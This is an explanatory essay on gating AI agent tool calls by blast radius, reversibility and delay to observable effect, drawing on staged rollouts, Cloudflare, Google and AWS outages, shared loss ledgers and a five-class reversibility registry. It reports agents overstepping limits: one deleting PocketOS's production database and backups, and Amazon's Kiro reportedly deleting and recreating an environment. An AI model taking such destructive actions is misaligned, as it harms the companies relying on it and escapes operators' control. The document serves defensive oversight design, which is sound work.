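# Gating AI agent actions by blast radius, reversibility and delay to observable effect

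## What staged rollouts assume, and which changes break the assumptions

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task someone gives it, such as tidying a customer database, by taking actions through software tools. The definition in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives running code, calling outside services and sending messages to other agents as examples. Most such actions are harmless, but a few can erase a company's records or take its website down, so whoever runs the agent needs a rule for which actions run at once, which wait, which a person must approve and which the system refuses. Engineers who run large online services have long worked on a similar problem. They change live systems that other people depend on, and they have learned, mostly from outages, which changes they can and cannot try out on a small scale.

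An agent acts through tool calls, each of which is a request to a program that reads or changes something. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to such programs, gives every tool a name and a description of its inputs. The model only produces text that chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, and the software around the model sends the request. Nothing changes until another program receives the request and carries it out, so a check can run before then.

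That check is a gate, a program outside the model that allows, delays, escalates or refuses an action before it runs. A gate is still needed after someone has approved the agent's plan. The plan describes the work in a few lines ("remove the unused test accounts"), and the agent then carries it out through a series of calls with exact inputs, many of which it writes only after it has the results of earlier ones. A person can approve a sensible plan and still get a call that deletes the wrong accounts. For this reason the gate in *KAIJU* (2026), a design for controlling agents, checks every tool call, including those the agent adds when it revises its plan halfway. It checks which tools the agent may use, how much impact the task's originator has authorised, and how much impact the call would have (0 for reading, 1 for writing, 2 for deleting). An outside service can also refuse the call.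 No single party, including the model, controls more than one of these checks.

A scale that runs from reading to deleting is a coarse start. Deleting one stale file and deleting a production database get the same rating unless the tool's author distinguishes them. The field of software operations has a better account of what makes a change dangerous.

### How a staged rollout works

A deployment is the release of a change into a live system. The change may be a new version of the software or new configuration, meaning the settings that govern how the software behaves. According to Google's chapter *Canarying Releases*, these two kinds of change trigger most of the company's incidents. Testing catches many faults before release, but some get through because a test environment never quite matches the live one. Releasing the change everywhere at once exposes the whole system to those faults.

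The usual defence is canary deployment, which takes its name from the birds that miners carried to warn them of gas. It goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers give the change to a small part of the system, the canary, and leave the rest, the control, as it was.
2. Real users' requests go to both parts, and monitoring software compares them on a few signs of health, such as the share of requests that fail and the time an answer takes.
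3. If the canary does clearly worse, the deployment system stops and rolls back, replacing the new version with the last one known to work.
4. If the two look alike after a set wait, the observation window, a larger share of the system gets the change and the comparison starts again.

In Google's worked example, a faulty version fails 20% of its requests and the canary receives 5% of the traffic, so the service as a whole fails only 1% of requests. This limits the harm to users, but monitoring that tracks only the total may miss the fault among ordinary errors, so engineers have to measure the canary and the control separately. Comparing the whole system before and after the change is a poor substitute, because the system behaves differently on a Monday than on a Sunday even when nothing is deployed. The canary also has to run at least as long as one piece of work takes. On a video-encoding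 service, for example, engineers learn little from a canary that ends before any video has finished encoding.

A small formula shows where the benefit comes from. Let *p* be the share of traffic that meets the change, *e* the share of those requests that fail, *D* the time until monitoring picks up the fault and *R* the time it takes to undo the change. The damage, in minutes of complete outage, is then about

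*p* × *e* × (*D* + *R*)

Google assumes for simplicity that detection and rollback take equally long with or without a canary. On that assumption, the whole reduction in damage comes from the canary's size, *p*, so a fault in a 5% canary does one twentieth of the damage it would do in a full release. The canary limits the blast radius, meaning everything the change can affect if it goes wrong, but does not make a fault less likely.

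The formula yields a small number only under three conditions. First, engineers must be able to apply the change to part of the system before the rest; otherwise *p* is 1 from the start. Second, the detection delay, which is the time from the change until its harm first becomes observable, must be shorter than the observation window; otherwise the rollout continues and *p* reaches 1 before anyone notices the harm. Third, engineers must be able to undo the change; otherwise *R* is unbounded and the damage from the canary is permanent.

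### Time and state

The condition about time gets the least scrutiny. In *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, Marc Brooker identifies two assumptions about it that usually go unstated. The first is that problems become visible some time after deployment, which seems true enough, since testing removes the trivial faults and leaves the subtle ones. The second is that they become visible soon enough for a wait between steps to catch a good share of them. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), wrote the company's internal guidance on deployment around 2015, but the essay is a personal view.

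It is much less certain that faults will appear during the wait between stages. Faults that depend on real data or real customers' behaviour tend to appear quickly once the change meets both. Others take longer than anyone is willing to wait. Brooker gives the example of a long outage at the games platform Roblox, triggered by a design flaw that had lain dormant for a long time. Clock time is also the wrong way to measure the wait, because software mostly fails while doing work, and a night with no users tests very little. Counting requests has a different problem, since the traffic that would expose the fault may not come until the end of the month. A later section discusses how long to wait in practice, with figures.

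Rollback restores the old software but doesn't undo what the new software did to the system's state, such as its stored records, queued requests and half-finished jobs. Brooker argues that rolling back can't repair state that a change has corrupted, lost or leaked, and that for systems that hold state, rollback "simply doesn't work".

That goes a little too far, because engineers can prepare for some of these cases. AWS describes a two-phase deployment for changing a data format. In the "Prepare" phase, every server learns to read both the old and new formats but still writes the old one. Servers start writing the new format in the "Activate" phase, and if engineers roll that phase back, every server can still read both formats. The technique works when the data is only in an unfamiliar format. It doesn't help when data has been deleted or leaked, and Brooker is right about those cases.

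### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, had two large outages within three weeks in late 2025 and published unusually detailed accounts of both.

The outage of 18 November began with a seemingly minor change to database permissions, made at 11:05 UTC, that let users see information about more tables. An automatic query that built a file for Cloudflare's bot-detection system had relied on seeing only one set of tables, and it now returned duplicates. The file normally had about 60 entries, but the duplicates pushed it past the fixed limit of 200 in the software that routes Cloudflare's traffic, and the software crashed. Because attackers change tactics quickly, Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in the network.

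As Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, reports, the majority of core traffic stopped flowing, for the first time in more than six years. ChatGPT, GitHub and X were among the services that went down, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Cloudflare’s Worst Outage Since 2019 Disrupts Global Internet*. Outside measurements by ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring company, put the first failures at about 11:30, which fits Cloudflare's own timeline. Core traffic was largely back at 14:30 and everything worked again at 17:06. (A later Cloudflare post gives the length of the outage as about two hours and ten minutes, which is hard to square with those times.)

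Releasing a change to one part of a system first is useful only if its effects stay in that part. Cloudflare was rolling out the permissions change gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time, but whenever the query ran on an updated part, it produced a bad file that went to the whole network. The staging made matters worse for a while, because good and bad files alternated. The network recovered and failed again every few minutes, so the engineers suspected an attack.

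The outage of 5 December is a cleaner case. To protect customers against a newly published security hole in React, a popular tool for building websites, Cloudflare was gradually enlarging the memory buffer in which it inspects requests. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger buffer. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they switched it off through the global configuration system, which has no gradual mode and reaches every server within seconds. Switching it off exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed in older software for many years.

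Cloudflare (2025) reports that the change went out at 08:47 and had reached the entire network by 08:48. Automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reverted the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back a minute later. For about 25 minutes, the sites of customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic had been returning errors.

Two of the three conditions held that morning. The harm showed within three minutes, and the undo took one minute once ordered. But the change was fully deployed two minutes before the alarm, so monitoring could only shorten the outage, not contain it. By the formula above, losing 28% of traffic for 25 minutes is equivalent to 7 minutes of complete outage. The same fault on a 5% canary, with the same slow reversal, would have been equivalent to about 20 seconds.

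In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely lists several large outages that followed the same pattern as Cloudflare's. At the monitoring company Datadog in 2023, machines around the world installed an operating-system update within the same time window, and the resulting outage cost $5 million. Running on three separate cloud providers did not protect Datadog, because the update reached machines on all three.

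### What Cloudflare changed

Two weeks after the December outage, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a repair programme subtitled "Fail Small". It identified the underlying gap as configuration changes, which could break the network as thoroughly as new software but skipped the gates that software had to pass. For each software release, the team responsible defined in advance how to measure success or failure, the order of the rollout and what to do if it went wrong. The new version went first to employees' traffic, then to free customers' and then to everyone else's, and the system reversed a bad release automatically.

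Cloudflare announced the end of the programme on 1 May 2026 (*Code Orange*, 2026). The main addition is Snapstone, an internal system that packages a configuration change and releases it in steps, with health monitoring and automatic rollback. It can handle a data file like November's or a switch like December's. Machines that receive a file they cannot read now keep using the last configuration that worked, an approach Cloudflare calls "fail stale". Some services also run as separate copies for separate groups of customers. In the system that runs customers' own code, changes start with the copy for free customers and move more slowly toward the most critical customers. Cloudflare still made more than 50 deployments to that system in one week.

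Cloudflare states that this work would have avoided both outages. Nobody can test that, but it is believable, because in both cases the harm appeared almost as soon as the bad configuration reached a machine, and a canary catches such faults well. A canary would do much less about a fault that took a month to show. Cloudflare also says only that configuration no longer spreads instantly "in most cases". Some exceptions are probably deliberate, because speed matters when a change defends against an attack already under way. Gergely adds that staged configuration slows every deployment and makes little sense for small companies whose products are still changing fast.

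The programme also caused an outage itself, and this one broke the condition about undoing changes. On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare introduced an automatic clean-up task to replace risky manual work. The task was supposed to fetch only the internet address ranges that customers had asked Cloudflare to remove. It left one value in its request blank, so the server returned every range, and the task began deleting them. In *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, Lorin Hochstein (2026) says that clean-up is always dangerous because nobody is ever completely sure that something is unused.

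The task deleted the ranges gradually, so an engineer was able to stop it after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 of the 4,306 were gone. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that most of the outage was spent on repair. Some customers could restore their own service from a control panel. For about 300 ranges, the task had also deleted the settings that tied them to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to push those settings out again to every machine. The last ranges came back at 23:03, more than four hours after the task had stopped. (The post gives the total as six hours and seven minutes, but its timeline adds up to an hour less.) Deleting the ranges gradually had limited the damage to about a quarter of them but did not make those ranges easier to repair.

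### Three questions for an agent's action

A gate can apply the conditions for a safe rollout to any tool call by checking how far the action reaches, whether anyone can undo it, and when any harm would become visible.

Blast radius, reversibility and delay to observable effect need to be assessed separately, because a good result on one does not make up for a bad result on another. The December change was easy to undo and its harm showed at once, yet it took down more than a quarter of the traffic. The February task spread slowly enough for an engineer to interrupt it, but the repair still took hours. Reversibility is also a matter of degree. Restoration returns the affected state exactly to what it was, while compensation, such as a refund, offsets the action but leaves some of its effects in place. *Parallax* (2026), a design that saves a copy of the state before an agent does anything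 destructive, can roll back changes inside the system it controls but does not guarantee the same for an email that has already been sent. A canary does not help in the hardest case, where an action affects everything of a given kind at once and the harm appears only long afterwards.

Existing labels for agents' tools only partly cover blast radius, reversibility and delay. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or able to reach outside its own environment. The destructive label relates to reversibility and the outside-contact label relates loosely to blast radius, but no label covers how long harm takes to appear. The labels are also only hints. A dishonest provider can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, and Model Context Protocol (2026) advises developers to keep actual safety guarantees in "deterministic controls",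 such as a gate.

An agent's tool call is more like a configuration change than a software release. It takes effect immediately, and by default nobody has written a rollout plan for it or decided what would count as failure. Cloudflare's configuration changes had the same problems before the repairs, and several features of agents make these problems worse.

Agents can act faster than monitoring can respond. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, along with the backups stored beside it. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, it did so in a single call, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Cloudflare's automatic alarms, which worked well in December, took three minutes. Monitoring cannot interrupt a single call, so a check could only have helped before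 the call ran.

Agents also take so many actions that even a small share of irreversible ones can be a large number. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, while 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. These figures are rough because an AI model classified the calls and could not always tell real actions from simulated ones, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 calls. Anthropic also observes that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. A gate that rates calls one at a time can miss their combined effect. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns of actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous", even where approval gates exist. For example, an agent might delete old backups one at a time, and each deletion is harmless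 until the last one, which leaves no backup.

A company may run hundreds of agents on the same model with the same instructions, and if those instructions contain a misleading line, many of the agents are likely to misread it in the same way on the same day. Brooker points out that spare servers protect a service only if they fail at different times, and that deployments are one of the main reasons they fail together. A hundred human operators would probably make somewhat different mistakes, and some would stop to ask a colleague. A limit of ten deletions per agent would still let a hundred identical agents make a thousand deletions based on the same mistake, so the gate has to count deletions across all the agents.

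## Measuring and limiting how far an action can reach

A gate must estimate a call's blast radius before the call runs. The easiest estimates come from counting. If an agent tries to delete every customer record that matches a filter, the gate can first run the same filter as a read-only query and count the matches. It can count the users attached to those records and the regions that use them in much the same way. For a payment, the amount is in the call's inputs. A count may be out of date by the time the deletion runs, so the database should also enforce the limit. It can make the deletions inside a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect all at once or not at all, and cancel the transaction if they exceed the limit.

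Counting the records an action changes understates its reach when much else depends on one of them. An encryption key is a single record, but deleting it makes all the data it protects unreadable. The gate therefore also needs a map of what depends on whatever the agent wants to change.

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that computes blast radius from such a map. The system repairs faults in applications made of many small services that call one another. For each proposed repair, it starts at the service the repair would act on and follows the dependencies outward for up to three steps. It scores each service by how strongly those paths connect it to the starting service, using weights learned from the effects of past repairs. The blast radius is the average score over all services, from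 0 to 1. In one example, restarting a database and clearing a cache are each 70% likely to fix the problem, but the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and clearing the cache has a blast radius of only 0.10.

The method has two weaknesses. The map is fixed at training time, but in some systems services appear and disappear within minutes. Also, a service is labelled as affected in the training data only if its response time, error rate or load changed within 60 seconds of the repair. A service that fails an hour later is labelled unaffected, so the estimate is too low for actions that cause harm slowly.

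Reach also depends on when the call runs. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google governs agents that work on its live systems. One example is draining a cell, which means steering users' traffic away from one group of machines. Draining is low-risk on an ordinary day but high-risk at a regional peak, when the remaining machines have little spare capacity. Google therefore assesses each action against current conditions, such as open incidents and deployments in progress, which a fixed label on the tool could not reflect.

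### A small edit with global reach

Engineers draw partitions, or boundaries, to keep a failure in one part of a system from spreading, and state shared across them is the hardest thing to spot in advance. Google Cloud had an outage involving such shared state on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the status page of an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report in full.

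Every request to Google Cloud passes through a program named Service Control, which checks that the customer has permission and is within quota. Service Control runs separately in each region and reads its policies from a regional database. The regions still share policy data, which replicates across the globe almost instantly because quotas apply worldwide.

On 29 May, Google added a feature for extra quota checks and released it region by region. The bug went unnoticed during the rollout because the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred in that time. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the regional tables, and copies reached every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

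Engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had built an off switch for the new code in advance, and it took effect everywhere within 40 minutes. One of the largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because all the restarting copies hit the same database at once and overloaded it. A failure that reaches far enough can also disable the tools people would use to notice it. Google's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began because the outage had taken down the system that publishes such notices, and some customers' monitoring failed because it ran on Google Cloud.

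A gate that counted edited rows would probably have given this change a low rating. An accurate rating would have had to account for which programs read the table, in how many regions, and how quickly copies spread. Google's main remedy is to slow that spread. It committed to replicating data in steps, with time to validate each one, even where the business wants near-instant consistency. As a result, regions will temporarily hold different values for a customer's quota.

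Two later incidents at Google show other ways a failure can cross a boundary. Google Cloud (2026) reports that in February a configuration change to a safety filter caused errors for nearly two hours on all the Gemini models offered through its cloud interface, because they all used that filter. In October, one data centre in London lost power. Customers in the two neighbouring zones, which still had power, also had errors and delays, partly because regional control software kept calling components in the zone without power and partly because diverted work used up the neighbouring zones' spare capacity. Neither incident involved an agent, but an agent that switched off the same data centre would have had the same reach.

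### What the call does and what the credentials allow

An estimate of a call's reach can be wrong, and then the damage is limited only by the agent's credentials, the keys and roles that other programs check before carrying out a request. An agent may ask to delete one test environment while it holds a role that could delete every environment in the company. A gate therefore needs both the estimated reach of the call and the maximum reach that the agent's credentials permit.

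A dispute about an outage at Amazon centers on this difference. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that a system at AWS had been down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. According to the technology news site GeekWire, which set out both sides, the newspaper's sources said engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee described this and another outage as "small but entirely foreseeable". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent reportedly had an operator's permissions, and nobody had to review its changes.

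Amazon replied in public that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. By its account the interruption affected one service, a tool with which customers track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. The company argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem, and it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* carries a further detail. Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts by default, Amazon said, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". (The two sides also disagree about the other outage. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon.)

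Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, though neither account establishes whether a person would have chosen to. But by Amazon's own account, the credentials gave more access than anyone intended, and no other safeguard blocked the deletion. Amazon's separation of regions did contain the failure, since the other 38 regions kept running.

Amazon gave a similar explanation for a later group of incidents. It said publicly that only one of them involved AI, and that the cause was not AI but systems that let a user error have "broader impact than it should have" (Fortune, 2026). CNBC and the Financial Times reported that internal documents had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the trend.

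### Limits on a single action

The surest way to limit an agent's reach is to limit its credentials. *AI in SRE* rules out agents that run with their developers' standing credentials, because one mistaken prompt could then bring down serving infrastructure worldwide. At Google, each agent has its own identity and gets only the permissions a job needs, when it needs them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends waiting until a call executes to fetch a short-lived credential from a secure store and add it to the call. The credential never appears in the text the model reads or writes, so nobody can trick the model into revealing it, and a stolen one soon expires. The drawback is that somebody has to decide in advance what a job needs. Agents are useful partly because they find ways of doing a job that nobody planned, so an agent with narrow permissions will sometimes stop halfway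 through a legitimate repair and wait for access.

Capping the records a call can affect or the money it can spend limits its reach further. In *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a design that protects agents from attacks that exhaust their resources, trusted infrastructure counts usage instead of relying on the agent's own report. It limits the number of calls, the time each may take and the size of the results. *KAIJU*, the design with the three-step impact scale, can also cap the impact level of a single tool, so an agent with a command-line tool capped at level 1 can run diagnostic commands but not destructive ones. Input checks also limit reach. *SoK* advises refusing any call that does not fit a strict format, and a rule that a deletion must name its targets would have stopped the Cloudflare clean-up task that sent a blank value. Caps add the most work to large routine jobs. With a cap of 100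 records per call, correcting a misspelt country name in 50,000 addresses takes 500 calls instead of one.

Rate limits, which Google sets specifically for agents, slow an agent down so that people or monitoring can catch up. They slow urgent repairs as much as mistakes, which is a problem when the agent's job is to end an outage. A circuit breaker stops all further calls once a signal, such as the error rate, crosses a threshold. Google combines automatic breakers with a "Red Button" that lets engineers pause every agent action in progress and block new ones. False alarms can trip a breaker and stop good work along with bad. If the breaker trips only on visible harm, it does nothing about harm that is slow to appear.

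Partitions give the firmest limit on an action's reach, if they are truly separate. An agent that holds a credential only for the European customer database cannot touch the American one, even if it misunderstands its task. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends nesting the barriers, with a sandbox around the process, then limits on files, network access, call rates and spending, so that an outer layer still holds when an inner one fails. It also notes that tighter containment leaves the agent able to do less, and calls finding the tightest sandbox that still permits the task the designer's central challenge. Google also builds a barrier into the tools. An agent cannot drain a cell directly and must go through a control system that checks that the other cells have capacity and applies one rate limit to all callers, human or not. In principle, this prevents any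 single call from taking down production.

All of these limits leave some work for people. Dai and colleagues measured how much in a test application of 41 services, using a setting that controls how many wrong repairs the system may make. At the loosest setting they tried, 16.2% of the system's decisions led to a repair that failed or made things worse, and it passed 18.4% of decisions to a human. At the tightest, such repairs fell to 7.8% of decisions, and the share passed to a human rose to 48.2%. The setting governs reversibility and uncertainty as well as reach, so these figures give only a rough idea of the effect of limiting reach alone.

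### How small actions add up

An agent can stay within every one of these limits on each call and still do great damage over an afternoon. Suppose a gate allows 100 records per call and the agent makes 400 calls an hour. A fault in its instructions makes it overwrite the wrong field, and someone notices after three hours. The damage can then reach

100 records × 400 calls × 3 hours = 120,000 records

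although no call broke a rule. The cap per call controls only the first factor. Halving it halves the damage, but it also halves the speed of all legitimate work, and if the fault takes a week to notice, the total is in the millions anyway.

A cumulative cap adds up what the agent has already done and refuses any call that would take the total over the limit. With a cap of 2,000 records a day, the faulty agent stops after its twentieth full call, about three minutes in, whether someone notices after three hours or ten. The cap also delays legitimate work. A job of 40,000 records that the agent could have finished in an hour would take 20 days unless somebody raised the limit. It is probably better to set a cap for each task, a little above the number of records the requester expects it to involve. A cap of 44,000 on that job would still prevent nearly two thirds of the damage in the example.

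How often the cap refills matters as much as its size. If a cap of 2,000 refills every midnight and the harm takes 30 days to show, the agent can damage 60,000 records before anyone has a reason to stop it. A cumulative cap gives a firm bound only if its period is longer than the detection delay.

The count must also include work that an agent delegates to other agents. If each helper started with a fresh allowance, an agent could exceed its limit by delegating. In *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, a helper's budget comes out of its parent's, so agents can't spend the same allowance twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let a parent increase its own budget by giving a helper a negative one. *Bounded Agents* (2026) applies the idea to reach. Each session begins with ceilings on cumulative blast radius and irreversible effects, among other things. The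 infrastructure keeps the tally, and the ceilings can only fall as agents delegate work.

Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated what happens when many agents have individual caps but no shared one. A company ran 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, and could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a day. On a quiet day, the agents bought at different times and stayed within that limit. When a price alert made buying look sensible to all of them at once, every order passed its local check, but the fleet exceeded the limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. Ten agents stayed within the limit, but 200 exceeded it by a factor of 9.7 and 1,000 by a factor of 48.

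Mohammadi's remedy is a shared ledger that works in three steps:

1. Before an action runs, the system estimates how much loss would remain after every available recovery. It uses a cautious figure, one that the real loss should exceed only one time in 20. For these purchases that is 52% of the order's value, although the average loss is 25%.
2. It reserves that amount in the accounts of the agent, its workflow and the whole company, all at once, and refuses the action if any account would go over.
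3. It confirms the charge when the action goes through and returns the money if the action is cancelled or successfully reversed.

Reserving part of a shared limit before acting prevents a race between agents. Without reservations, if two agents both check a total of 1,900 records against a limit of 2,000 before either acts, each can add 100 and bring the total to 2,100. With the ledger, no run exceeded the limit at any fleet size, and actual losses settled at about 48% of the limit because the charges were conservative. An attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into many small orders got the full amount past the individual caps but only $459,000 past the ledger.

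A circuit breaker did worse in the same simulation. It stopped the fleet at 1.03 times the limit when it had instant information about losses, but at 2.2 times when that information was 50 time steps old, which was hardly better than having no shared control. The orders had already gone out by the time the breaker detected a loss.

The ledger let through all the routine purchases before the alert but only 14% of the orders in the rush. The company therefore saved a lot of money if the alert was false, but missed most of a good opportunity if it was real. The guarantee also holds only in the units that the ledger charges. If someone labels a final transfer as refundable, or the losses are more closely linked than was assumed when the prices were set, the real loss can exceed the limit even when the ledger shows a total within it. Mohammadi regards pricing as the main unsolved problem. The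 figures come from a simulation with chosen parameters, so the factor of 48 is not a forecast for any real company, though the underlying arithmetic is hard to dispute.

### Agents that fail together

The purchasing agents did so much damage because they all acted on the same cue. Brooker calculates how much simultaneous failures reduce the benefit of redundancy. A machine that is down for one month a year is available about 92% of the time. With two such machines, either of which can carry the load, availability is about 99.3% if they fail independently, and with three it is about 99.95%. If the machines all fail at the same time, availability stays at 92% with either two or three.

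The same calculation applies to the common safeguard of having more agents check the first agent's work. Suppose each of three agents would wrongly approve a harmful deletion 8% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three approve it about once in 2,000 cases. If they run on the same model and misread the request in the same way, all three approve it in 8% of cases, and the two extra checks add no protection. They may even do harm, since unanimous agreement looks like evidence. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that matching answers from agents built on one model can appear reliable simply because they match.

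Real agents fall somewhere between the two extremes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had groups of agents bet on the answers to two-choice questions and measured how often they were wrong together. For *N* agents whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent agents they are worth is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

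Copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.70, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. Adding more copies barely helps, because this effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation, and the measured number stayed flat from 5 agents to 40. The market of ten did no better than one agent alone (67.6% correct against 70.2%). Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, raised the effective number to about 2, and mixing models from different families raised it to about 2.2. These were small models answering trivia-like questions, so the exact numbers may not apply to agents that change databases.

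Mixing models may help less as the models become more capable. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studied agents in simulated financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies err together more than two weak ones from the same company. Begin and colleagues cite an earlier survey of more than 350 models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which also found that shared errors increase with capability. A second provider also adds cost and upkeep. An operator should measure how often the two models fail on the same cases before counting them as separate safeguards.

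Correlated errors raise the worst case even when the average number of errors stays the same. Suppose 100 agents each have a cap of 2,000 records a day and a 1% chance each day of misreading their instructions, so that on average one agent a day is faulty. If the errors are independent, a typical bad day has one or two faulty agents and at most 4,000 damaged records. If all the agents misread the same line together, nothing goes wrong on 99 days in 100, but on the remaining day they can damage 200,000 records. An operator who sets the caps based on the average, or on three quiet months, will set them far too high. A cap shared by all the agents avoids this, but each team needs a smaller allowance within it, or one busy agent will use up the day's total and leave the rest idle.

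## Classifying actions by whether they can be undone

A cap of 2,000 records a day limits how many records a faulty agent can damage, but the final loss depends on how many can be restored. With a backup from the previous night, 2,000 overwritten addresses are a nuisance rather than a serious loss. Before the call runs, the gate has to assess whether the action can be undone, although nobody has yet tried to undo it.

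### What a claim of reversibility must state

People often call an action reversible because the tool has an undo command. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, ask for more. They set three requirements for exact restoration:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever took the action can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
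- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An action can meet one requirement for reversibility and fail another. An audit log may record every access right that an agent removed, but the agent may lack the authority to restore them. If an agent publishes a customer's phone number by mistake, it can restore the old page a minute later, but anyone who read the number still has it. A useful claim of reversibility therefore specifies what can be restored, from which saved copy, by whom, and who may have seen the change in the meantime.

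When an action can't be undone, compensating for it may be good enough. An airline may cancel a wrong booking for a fee, and an agent can follow a wrong email with a correction, though the recipient will still have read the original. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as compensable only if whatever can't be repaired is limited and acceptable, and the cost is knowable in advance. Being able to issue a refund isn't enough to meet those conditions. If an agent charges the wrong customer's card, a refund returns the money but not any overdraft fee the charge caused.

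### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi turn these distinctions into five classes. The examples below come from their registry, a list of rated tools. Git is a program that keeps the history of a set of files, and SQLite is a small database stored in a single file.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Showing the changes waiting in Git | Act |
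| R1, restorable | The agent writes back a saved state that no outsider has seen change | Recording a commit (a saved version) in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known second action, at a limited and known cost | Creating a table in SQLite | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab that may hold unsaved text | Ask every time |
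| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Running a database command that overwrites data | Never act alone |

R3 also includes changes to access rights, credentials and service availability. A person can still authorise an action labelled R4.

A call takes the class of its worst effect, so one that edits a private file and posts the result publicly is R4. A call's inputs can lower its class, but only if they match a narrow form that someone has declared safe. A rule that looked for dangerous words would miss too many dangerous calls, because a database command that begins with SELECT, which normally reads data, can call a function that writes it.

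A call that isn't in the registry defaults to R4. Calls to a new tool therefore interrupt somebody until a reviewer has rated the tool, which is annoying for a team that adds tools weekly. The opposite default would let an agent freely run a destructive tool that nobody had reviewed.

A backup can lower a class if the system confirms it first:

1. The operator declares which state to save, how to restore it and how long to keep the copy.
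2. Before the call runs, the system makes the copy and confirms that it exists.
3. The gate treats the call as R1 and puts a reference to the copy in the audit log. If the copying fails, the original class applies.

Overwriting a private file can drop from R4 to R1 in this way. The lower class covers only what is in the copy, not a payment, a second file or an automatic job that the edit sets off. No backup can lower the class of a disclosure. The classifier also relies on the deployment's statement that the copy is complete, so a backup that silently skips half the files would still lower the class.

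### How far to trust the labels

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol. Its entries, which Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI assistance, are still drafts. About 62% of the tools change nothing, and 115 of the other 203 are in R4. Anthropic found a much lower share, with only 0.8% of agents' calls appearing irreversible, but it counted calls rather than tools, and agents probably call the harmless tools much more often.

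Basing a gate on the protocol's own labels would take less work, because tool providers have already written many of them. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into classes. They assigned read-only tools to R0, tools that reach outside their own environment to R4, destructive tools that stay inside it to R3, and the rest to R1. The translated class differed from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, about a quarter. It was stricter for 85 tools and laxer for 33. The translation never produced R2, because the protocol has no label for compensation.

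For 61 tools, switching a gate from the registry to the protocol's labels would change whether it asks a person. It would start asking about 41 of them and let the other 20 through without asking. Ten of those 20 were labelled read-only, although the registry put them in R4. The registry is itself a draft, so these figures measure disagreement but don't establish which classification is right.

In a check of the registry, Sufi reviewed 150 tools, rated 148 and matched the draft rating on only 75. Sufi rated 67 tools higher than the draft did and six lower. This was not an independent test, because Sufi is one of the registry's two authors and mostly approved ratings that an AI model had proposed in batches. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, which are the hardest to rate. If the sampled tools are typical of their classes, about 74% of the whole registry would match, largely because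 most tools only read data.

The breakdown by class is more worrying than the total. The review left 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but only one of 31 in R1. Of the other 30, it moved 15 to R2 and 15 to higher classes. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change before it was undone and who would undo it. R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking first, so a wrong label does the most damage there. An operator should probably put a tool in R1 only after trying the recovery.

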